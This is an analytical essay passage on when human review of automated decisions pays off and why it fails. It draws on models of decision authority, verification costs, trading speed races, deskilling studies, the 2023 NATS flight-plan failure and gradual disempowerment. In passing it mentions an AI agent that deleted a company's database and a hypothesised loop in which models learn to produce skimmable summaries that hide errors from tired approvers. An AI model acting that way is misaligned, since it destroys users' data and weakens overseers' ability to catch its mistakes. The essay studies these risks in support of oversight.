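Many companies review only the decisions that look suspicious. Suppose the haulier's software flags a tenth of its decisions, and 6% of those are wrong. With L back at $1,000, reviewing a flagged decision saves the haulier $30 on average. Only about 0.44% of the other decisions are wrong, so reviewing one of those saves about $2.20. The haulier should review the flagged tenth and leave the rest. This works as long as errors look unusual. CrowdStrike's faulty update passed an automated check, so a person who reviewed only flagged updates would never have seen it.

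Rare disasters distort the calculation in another way. Suppose one decision in 100 million causes a loss of $1 billion, and a reviewer would catch half of these errors. Review is again worth $5 per decision to society as a whole. But if the company is worth $100 million, its owners can lose no more than that, so review is worth only 50 cents per decision to them.

### Who gets the final say

The formula treats d as fixed, but people may put less effort into a decision when they expect the machine to get it right. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a company that must give either an employee or an AI the final say on a decision they both work on.

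The company can choose among several projects, but nobody knows at first which is which. One is best for the company. Another is best for the employee and worth a fraction α as much to the company. The rest are so harmful that doing nothing is better than guessing. The AI identifies the projects with probability E, at no extra cost, and always picks the company's favourite. The employee identifies them with probability e, which rises with effort, and picks their own favourite. If whoever has the final say learns nothing, they accept the other's recommendation. With the company's best project worth 1, the company can expect:

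AI has the final say: E + (1 − E) × e × α

Employee has the final say: e × α + (1 − e) × E

An employee works less hard when the AI makes the final decision, because the employee's findings then matter only if the AI fails. Athey and colleagues describe this as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Even an employee who makes the final decision works less hard if the AI offers an acceptable backup.

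Suppose the best project is worth $100 and α is 0.8. With the effort costs from one of the paper's examples, an employee working without an AI always identifies the projects, and the company gets $80. The company then installs an AI that identifies them half the time and gives it the final say. The employee's success rate also falls to half, so the company gets $50 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $80 = $70 and is worse off than without the AI. The AI would have to succeed 75% of the time for the company to get $80 again. If the employee keeps the final say and values the company's favourite half as much as their own, their success rate is 75% and the company gets $72.50.

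In this model, a company should always give the AI the final say if E is at least as large as α, that is, if the AI's reliability outweighs what the company gains from the employee's choices. If the AI is weaker and the employee largely shares the company's interests, the employee should often keep the final say. The company may even prefer a less reliable AI to a better one, because the better one would make the employee stop trying. These results are theoretical, and the model leaves out bonuses, repeated decisions and harm to outsiders.

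The same effect gives the company even less reason to keep paying for reviewers, although fewer errors get through overall. If better software halves the haulier's error rate to 0.5% and reviewers relax, so that the share of errors they catch (d) falls from 50% to 30%, a review saves only $1.50. Errors that get through fall from 0.5% of decisions to 0.35%.

### Competition over speed

Competition can make review unaffordable even for a company that wants it, as it does in share trading.

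In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) model several trading firms that receive the same public news at the same instant. One of them has an offer to sell shares at the old price. When the news raises the shares' value, that firm tries to cancel its offer while the others try to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive takes effect. With ten equally fast firms, the seller has only a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. The seller covers its expected losses by offering slightly worse prices to everyone, so ordinary investors pay for the race. Firms keep spending on speed until the spending uses up the available profit.

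The real market behaved much as the model would suggest. Budish and colleagues looked at brief price differences between a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that both track the S&P 500. As firms became much faster, the typical difference went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives an example of the spending on speed, a private $300 million project to lay a cable between the two cities that cut about three milliseconds from a round trip.

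Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later measured these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using data that included the losing firms' failed messages as well as the winners' trades. Ordinary trading data show only the winner. Their data covered 2.2 billion messages to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. The races added a cost of about $50 to every $1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at around $5 billion a year for the world's share markets, though this extrapolates from one exchange, and the data are now more than a decade old.

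Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and process them together at a single price. A firm that is a thousandth of a second faster would then rarely gain anything. This would end most of the waste, but people still wouldn't decide individual trades, because a tenth of a second is far too short for a person to review an order. Trading halts do give people time, because they stop every firm at once.

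One exchange may have little reason to change alone. The change might attract customers at first, but rivals could copy it, and all the exchanges would then lose income from selling faster connections. A regulator could require all exchanges to make the change. The haulier in the earlier example can restore review whenever it is willing to pay $8, whereas a trading firm needs its competitors to slow down too.

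### When checking costs more than the work

AI agents can make work cheaper without making it any cheaper to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to check = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

A company automates a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs no more than its "verification budget", which plays the same role as p × d × L in the review formula.

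Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, has an experience score of 2 and can spend up to $50 per check. A software repair whose results appear in six minutes costs 100 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = $5 to check. A change to a delivery schedule whose effects take ten hours to appear costs $500 to check. The expert would need ten times as much experience to check it for $50. Doubling the computing power would halve the cost of automating both tasks but would not change the cost of checking them.

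| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Agents do the work and people check it ("safe industrial zone") | Agents do the work and nobody checks it properly ("runaway risk zone") |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work and others can check it ("human artisan zone") | People do the work and rely on their own judgement ("pure tacit zone") |

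As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top one. Catalini and colleagues expect many to land in the top right, because companies keep the savings from unchecked agents while other people bear much of the risk. They express the harm as:

harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work people can check) × amount of agent work

Alignment here is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely agents do what people want. If alignment is 0.9, agents do 1,000 units of work, and people can check 60% of it, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. If the amount of work triples and the share people can check falls to 50%, the harm rises to 150, even though alignment has not changed.

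Companies could use a second AI to check the first. Suppose this costs the haulier 10 cents per decision, but the second AI shares most of the first one's blind spots and catches only 5% of its errors. The check still saves the haulier 50 cents, so it is worth buying. The haulier could then truthfully say that it checks every decision, even though the check misses 19 errors out of 20. Catalini and colleagues warn of this kind of false confidence. They also expect expertise to decline as AI agents take over the junior jobs where people now gain it.

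The model's gloomy result follows largely from its assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that computing power can grow without limit and human time can't, so the gap between them has to widen unless something else changes. They don't estimate from data how much work is already too expensive to check. The waiting time also varies, from seconds for a Kubernetes repair to days for a hurricane forecast. Better monitoring and simulation could shorten some of these waits. Catalini and colleagues recommend both, along with liability and insurance rules that would make companies pay for the harm their agents cause.

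In all three models, somebody can still change the outcome. An owner can give the employee the final say, a regulator can change how exchanges work, and a legislature can make companies pay for harm. The arguments about society as a whole are about whether this remains true once enough organisations have made the same choices.

### Haff's technosphere

Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, argues that the linked network of the world's people and technological artefacts is "largely beyond human control". This network, which Haff calls the technosphere, includes governments, schools and farms as well as machines. Nobody designed it as a whole. It grew piece by piece, and it keeps running although nobody understands how all of it works. Haff's reason for doubting human control is that the technosphere can behave in more ways than any would-be controller knows about or can regulate.

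The reasoning draws on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who showed that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't keep a room at 20 degrees during a heatwave. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, turns this into rules, one of which is that most people can't significantly influence the behaviour of large technological systems. In a conversation with Hörl, Haff compares people to molecules in a wave and says that people may have authority locally, but "at the large scale the system runs itself".

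Haff also says the technosphere has a purpose, its own survival, but adds that this implies neither consciousness nor intention. The argument about control does not depend on the claim about purpose, which is harder to test.

Ashby's principle rules out complete control, but people can often control one important quantity without controlling everything that affects it. Grid operators keep the frequency near 50 Hz without knowing which appliances are on. Governments did something similar for the ozone layer, although none of them controlled the world's chemical industry. In 1987, two years after the British team reported the Antarctic ozone hole, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which went on to phase out production of most of the chemicals responsible.

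Other writers on the technosphere are more hopeful about steering it. Gaian Systems replies to Haff that people have "some small hope of steering" it. *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude* expects AI to help manage it, though it concedes that the idea has an air of hubris. *Does the technosphere exist?*, on technosphere.blog, agrees with Haff that the technosphere is autonomous but traces this to the rise of capitalism. If that is right, its autonomy comes from how people organise the economy, and different laws might reduce it. That would be much harder if the autonomy came from complexity alone.

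Haff's argument would apply even if people made every decision themselves, because they would still be parts of a system too complicated for any of them to control. So if Haff is right, people never controlled the whole system, and automation can take away only their local authority.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from nearly the opposite premise, that people do influence the economy, culture and government. It argues that they could lose this influence without any sudden takeover by AI.

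People exert some of their influence over governments and economies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible kind matters more, which people have because these systems need them to function. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and soldiers can refuse orders. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies therefore depend on people to make their products and to buy them. The dockworkers who won limits on automation in 2025 had this kind of influence, because the ports couldn't run without them.

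If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies to use it and to supervise it less. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. As organisations come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less money and bargaining power to object with. None of this requires anyone to intend the overall result or any AI to seek power.

The effects can also spread from one system to another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would limit the practice. Attempts to fix a problem in one system may also create one in another. If a government supports people who no longer earn wages, it protects their incomes but gains power over them, because it no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in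 which people stay prosperous but lose most of their influence, from one in which they can't secure even basic necessities. They consider the second serious enough to threaten human survival.

They expect laws that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. For example, if the law makes the haulier keep a review that costs $8 and saves $5, the haulier can cut its losses by making the review cheaper, perhaps by having employees approve decisions faster than they can check them. It would then comply with the law but get almost none of the review's benefit.

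The doubtful step in the argument is that institutions will serve people less once they need them less. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and remains one. Institutions that people build while they have bargaining power may therefore outlast it. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices, courts and army, so Norway isn't a full test of the argument.

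The argument is also mainly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that people still guided most economic activity and that automated systems made a small share of the choices in areas such as trading and logistics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. If people notice the early harm and slow the technology down, the later steps may never happen.

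*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific chain of causes. It begins after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. AI systems that select information to hold attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers. As governments respond to these crises, human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive compared with AI recommendations, so governments bypass it more often. The officials who could have questioned the recommendations leave or lose practice, which makes human deliberation even easier to bypass. Eventually people still vote and hold office, but they can no longer challenge the AI systems' choices or update the values that earlier designers built into those systems.

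Each link is plausible, and the second half of the chain could happen without AGI. A grid company could lose its ability to question a forecasting program in the same way. But Sahoo's numbers add little support. In the paper's equation for human capacity, delegation and disuse reduce capacity and nothing raises it, so the paper assumes permanent decline rather than demonstrating it. The historical test also contains a large error. Sahoo puts US federal spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86% of the total, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share would be nearer 5%.

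### Three replies

One reply to these arguments is that institutions have restored human control before. US exchanges introduced trading halts after the crash of 1987. The Weather Service ordered its offices to resume their morning balloon launches after months of gaps. AWS turned off its address software worldwide until it could fix the fault. In each case an organisation noticed a failure and had the authority to respond.

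Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these institutions still depended on people, so the cases are weak evidence about a world in which they don't. That is fair, but it makes their claim hard to test, because they could explain any success the same way. The Weather Service brought people back to do a job, while the exchanges gained a limit on programs that still make nearly all the individual decisions. A limit is easier to restore than a job, because it doesn't require staff who still know how to do the work.

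Delegating decisions can increase control over outcomes. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees makes fewer decisions than someone who feeds a stove all evening, but has more control over the temperature. Similarly, in the model by Athey and colleagues, when an employee wants something quite different from what the company wants, giving a reliable AI the final say brings the company closer to its own goal.

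In that model, however, the employee loses the power that the company gains. Software that tells warehouse workers which shelf to visit gives managers more control over the warehouse and workers less control over their day. Whether delegation increases "human control" therefore depends on which humans are meant. Managers also need to be able to change the software's goals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will increasingly determine those goals, so that a manager who chooses a different one soon loses the business.

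The third reply is that people were never in control. Before the Iberian blackout, engineers had chosen every protection setting on the grid, yet nobody knew how the settings would all interact. Haff's view implies the same about the whole economy. This is a good objection to the claim that people once steered these systems well. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues, who claim only that economies and governments have served human interests fairly well because they needed people. A system that nobody controls can still respond to millions of workers, customers and voters, and it can become less responsive to them.

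### Observations that would favour each side

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of economic output, AI's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. These figures would measure how far machines have replaced people, but they wouldn't settle the dispute, because machines could make more decisions while people gained control over the results. Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations, but a low count is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Observing what happens when people try to change something would be more useful.

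| Situation | Evidence that influence is declining | Evidence for the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Some companies keep careful review | They lose business to rivals that drop it | They keep their customers or gain new ones |
| An automated system fails badly | Its owner restarts it unchanged because nobody can do the work without it | Its owner changes the limits or takes decisions back, and the change lasts |
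| A regulator sets a new goal | Results barely change, or the activity moves abroad | Results change as the regulator intended |
| An industry stops needing most of its workers | Workers and nearby residents lose their say over it | They keep it through elections, courts and regulators |
| Researchers compare failures before and after automation | People used to correct more of them | People correct at least as many now |

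The last comparison is the most relevant to whether people were in control to begin with, but it is also the hardest to make because few organisations recorded how well people made decisions before automating them.

The US grid may soon provide evidence of what happens when a regulator sets a new goal. PJM has proposed that existing large data centres be required, by January 2028, to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. If the federal regulator approves the rule and a fault like the one in July 2026 then disconnects a few hundred megawatts instead of about 3,800, that would show an institution changing the combined effect of settings that many companies had chosen separately. If the companies win exemptions, or thousands of megawatts still disconnect at once, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that organisations find ways around rules that cost them too much.

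## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

In the haulage example, the value of a review depended on the reviewer catching half of the software's errors. Real supervisors may catch far fewer because their attention lapses, they trust the machine too much, they lose the skill to judge its work, or they have too little time or information. A company that blames all of this on carelessness will probably choose the wrong remedy. For example, telling engineers to concentrate won't help if they can't see where the fault is.

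### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known analysis of the problem is psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants. It begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible, starting with the routine parts because they are predictable. Operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

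Operators get little practice when a machine controls the process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has only watched the machine for years may perform like the novice. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often.

Operators who only monitor a plant also know less about its current state than those who run it by hand. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm may have to act without that preparation. Operators of automated plants usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they face an unusual problem with less practice and less information than a manual operator would have.

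Checking the machine while it works normally is also hard. Companies often automate a decision because software can take more into account than a person can, and do it faster. So the supervisor can't repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

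The argument is weaker for processes that can safely stop. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a failed lift can stay stopped until a mechanic arrives, so nobody needs to practise driving it by hand.

### Attention and trust

Bainbridge's evidence on attention came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter over the next hour and a half. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a strong reading, since Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the later jumps. But the pointer made about two dozen jumps an hour, while a control-room operator may wait months for a serious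 fault.

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect a supervisor who is alert and has that evidence on the screen. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simulated flying task, some of whom had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag something the gauges showed, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of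 the time.

Professional pilots make these mistakes too. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, cites error rates of around 55% in classic simulator studies where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the problem. That figure alone doesn't show how often they would have erred without automation, a comparison the students' results include, though students in a laboratory had much less at stake.

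An aid can still improve the overall result while making its supervisor worse. Suppose people act on every event the aid reports and miss 41% of those it leaves out. Then:

share of events missed = share the aid leaves out × 0.41

If the aid leaves out 2% of events, people miss 0.8% overall, compared with 3% when they work alone. If it leaves out 10%, they miss 4.1% and would do better without it. The break-even point is about 7%. A company therefore needs to test the person and the machine together, because neither one's score alone shows whether the aid helps.

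### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark possible growths on the screen in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it.

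The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

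Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the rate without AI in the first period. That could mean they had become less careful in all examinations, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

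*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, has since found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, so the AI made little difference to them. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards. Nearly all of that remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period.

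Both results could be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, in which case "skill loss" may be the wrong name for it. The Polish doctors were still practising without AI, since nearly half their later examinations were unaided. They may have got used to the AI's help and searched less thoroughly on the days it was off. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

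These studies are weak evidence about infrastructure. A doctor using AI still handles the instrument and searches the same kind of images many times a week, but a grid operator may never have restarted a grid after a total blackout. Three months of colonoscopies can't show how ten years without practice would affect an operator's ability to do that.

### One flight plan stops Britain's system

People with the right skills still need time to use them. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. Most drivers were much quicker, but a system designed for the typical driver will give the slowest too little time.

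When Britain's flight planning system failed on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, air traffic engineers had hours to respond but lacked information. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the failure in detail. NATS, which runs air traffic control in UK airspace, uses software to read each flight plan and pass the British part of the route to controllers. At 8:32 a.m. that day, the software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

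The software looked for the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point but rejected the first two candidates for the exit because European software had added them to the airline's original plan. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

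The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup system took over, read the same plan with the same software and disconnected too. All of this took about 20 seconds. The software had processed more than 15 million plans, none with this combination. NATS later found that the 2018 version contained a check that would have set this one plan aside for staff and continued processing the rest. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, had left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021.

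Staff now had to type in flight plans at seven terminals that NATS kept for correcting the few plans the software rejected. They could enter about 60 an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. The controllers' system held enough plans for four hours, but these were going out of date as flights changed. NATS began restricting flights at 11 a.m., to 360 an hour at first and to 30 an hour by 1 p.m.

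Meanwhile, the engineer on site had tried restarting the software and, at 9:06, called a specialist who was on call at home. Remote fixes failed, and the specialist reached the site at 11:47, three and a quarter hours after the failure. Restarting the equipment also failed, because another system kept the troublesome plan at the front of its queue and resent it at every reconnection. NATS called a more senior engineer at 11:53, as those restarts began, but the engineer didn't recognise the error message. Frequentis Comsoft joined a call at 12:39 and, by its own estimate, found the solution within half an hour of being contacted. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

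The repair took 1 hour and 48 minutes from when NATS called the supplier at 12:39. If NATS had called at 9:06 and the repair had taken the same time, the system would have been back at 10:54, six minutes before the restrictions began. An earlier repair might well have taken longer, because by 12:39 NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes. Still, the order in which people called for help probably did more damage than a shortage of time.

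Controllers kept the aircraft safe, and the review found no safety incidents caused by the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by over three hours and at least another 300,000 were delayed for less time. The review panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to do 80% of the software's work by hand in the busiest seven months. More typing would also mean more mistakes. The panel agreed that hiring the extra staff wasn't worthwhile, but it wanted better-qualified engineers on site at busy times and software that could set aside a bad flight plan without stopping.

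### Approving what an agent does

AI agents can wear out a supervisor's attention even when nothing goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one permission request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Supervisors also have their own work to do, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. They cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

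Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, tired users will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries. The next model will then produce more such summaries, making errors harder for its users to spot.

This position paper doesn't measure how quickly approval fatigue sets in or how many errors people miss because of it. Much of its evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and older automation. The authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The feedback loop is also still a hypothesis.

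People may supervise an agent better if it asks for approval less often. If an agent asks 400 times a day and its user has 40 minutes for checking, each request gets six seconds. If it asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, each gets two minutes. This works only if the software can identify which actions are risky. Where it can't, as with the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, tighter permissions are a better safeguard than a request for approval.

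In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight such policies require. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones. The requirement also does harm, because it leads officials and the public to believe that a flawed algorithm is safe to use. Even a rule requiring supervisors to watch for automation bias, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, doesn't enable them to overcome it.

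Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public can review the proposal. The evidence that people supervise algorithms badly is fairly strong. It is harder to show that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms, because nobody knows which ones they would have adopted without the rules. Green also writes about government decisions, often about individuals, where people may disagree about the correct answer, whereas a power company can at least test whether its operators notice a simulated fault.

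### Which remedies work

Good evidence supports rest as a remedy for lapses of attention. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. Rotating between tasks may help in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between work with AI and work without it, to preserve their skills. The Polish doctors were in effect already doing this, but their unaided results still fell, so rotation alone may not be enough.

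Planting errors can help reviewers notice faults that would otherwise be too rare to catch. Airports use software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and immediately afterwards notifies the screener that they were fake. This suits visual searches, where Wolfe and colleagues showed that rarity affects detection. Companies can also use planted errors to estimate *d*, the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a company plants 50 errors and its reviewers find 30, they catch about 60%, give or take roughly 14 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove any that the reviewers miss before they take effect. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling people about each planted error soon afterwards should reduce that risk.

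Manual practice needs to include the thinking as well as the handling. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. An hour of steering by hand while a computer navigates would therefore leave out the skills that most need practice. For grid operators and network engineers, the equivalent practice is diagnosing a fault that the instructor hasn't named.

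Better displays can reduce automation bias, but the most convenient display isn't always the best. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown an explanation of the AI's suggestion. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses software by customer satisfaction may reject those designs. Bainbridge suspected that operators would learn less about a plant if its display was so clear that they never had to work anything out.

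There is less formal evidence for fallback drills, since few organisations compare how drilled and undrilled teams handle a real failure. But drills can expose problems that nobody would find by reviewing written plans. During the 2023 failure, NATS's telephone conference system couldn't cope with all the airlines and airports that needed information. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel thought that realistic testing would have revealed this. The panel recommended regular rehearsals across the industry, nearly a decade after a report on a December 2014 failure had criticised the lack of joint planning.

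A drill shouldn't test only whether staff follow the written procedure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and design often treat people's variability as a fault, although few of these measures would work without it. In August 2023, NATS staff picked out individual flights that could safely leave despite the restrictions. A drill that penalised such deviations from the plan would teach staff not to make useful exceptions.

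Most of this evidence comes from cockpits, laboratories and X-ray screens. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular work without AI for people who supervise agents, but they offer no trials showing how well these measures work in that setting.

### When the human step should go

Some decisions leave no time for any of these remedies. Bainbridge argues that if a failure develops within seconds and gives no warning, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the system if engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Protective relays on power lines handle failures this fast. If an operator had to approve each disconnection, the fault would have time to destroy equipment.

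A human instruction can also conflict with one from a machine that has better information. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems coordinated to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who couldn't see those instructions, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system if a controller contradicts it.

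Automatic action is safer only if something limits the machine's own mistakes. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't recover in time. Before removing a human check, a company should therefore measure what it catches, planting errors if necessary, and have another safeguard in place, such as a second sensor or a limit enforced by separate software. If reviewers catch almost nothing, removing them loses little protection and frees them for work where they can help.

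Some actions are irreversible, hard for people to check and impossible to limit with other software. Removing the human reviewer doesn't make these actions any less dangerous, and a reviewer who approves everything only makes them look safer. The company can slow them down enough for someone to check them properly, or it can stop the machine from taking them.

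## Who answers when an automated system fails

When a failure gets past every safeguard, the people it harms may want an explanation, compensation and sometimes punishment, but they often get only one of these. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout explained what had happened in great detail but had no mandate to assign liability. Insurers paid Marks & Spencer £100 million after its cyberattack, regardless of who was to blame.

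In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber settled with the family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

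An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no person or organisation can be made to explain it, pay for it or change its practice. The word "responsible" can make such gaps hard to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often equate responsibility with who must legally pay, and so overlook the duty to explain what happened.

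The two aims can also conflict, because a frank account of a failure helps anyone who wants to sue. US law therefore bars the use of federal crash investigators' reports in damages suits. Software companies that publish reports on their own outages generally get no such protection.

### Why responsibility goes missing

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. People are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine's manual describes how it will behave, so the operator is responsible for using it as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently.

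Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover's choice depended on what it had recorded on Mars. If nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

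The argument fits machines that keep learning while they work, but many neural networks in infrastructure don't. ECMWF, for example, finishes training and testing its weather network before putting it into service. Nobody can predict each of the network's errors, but staff can measure how large they usually are. Matthias also concedes that a company selling lifts that learn might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the risks.

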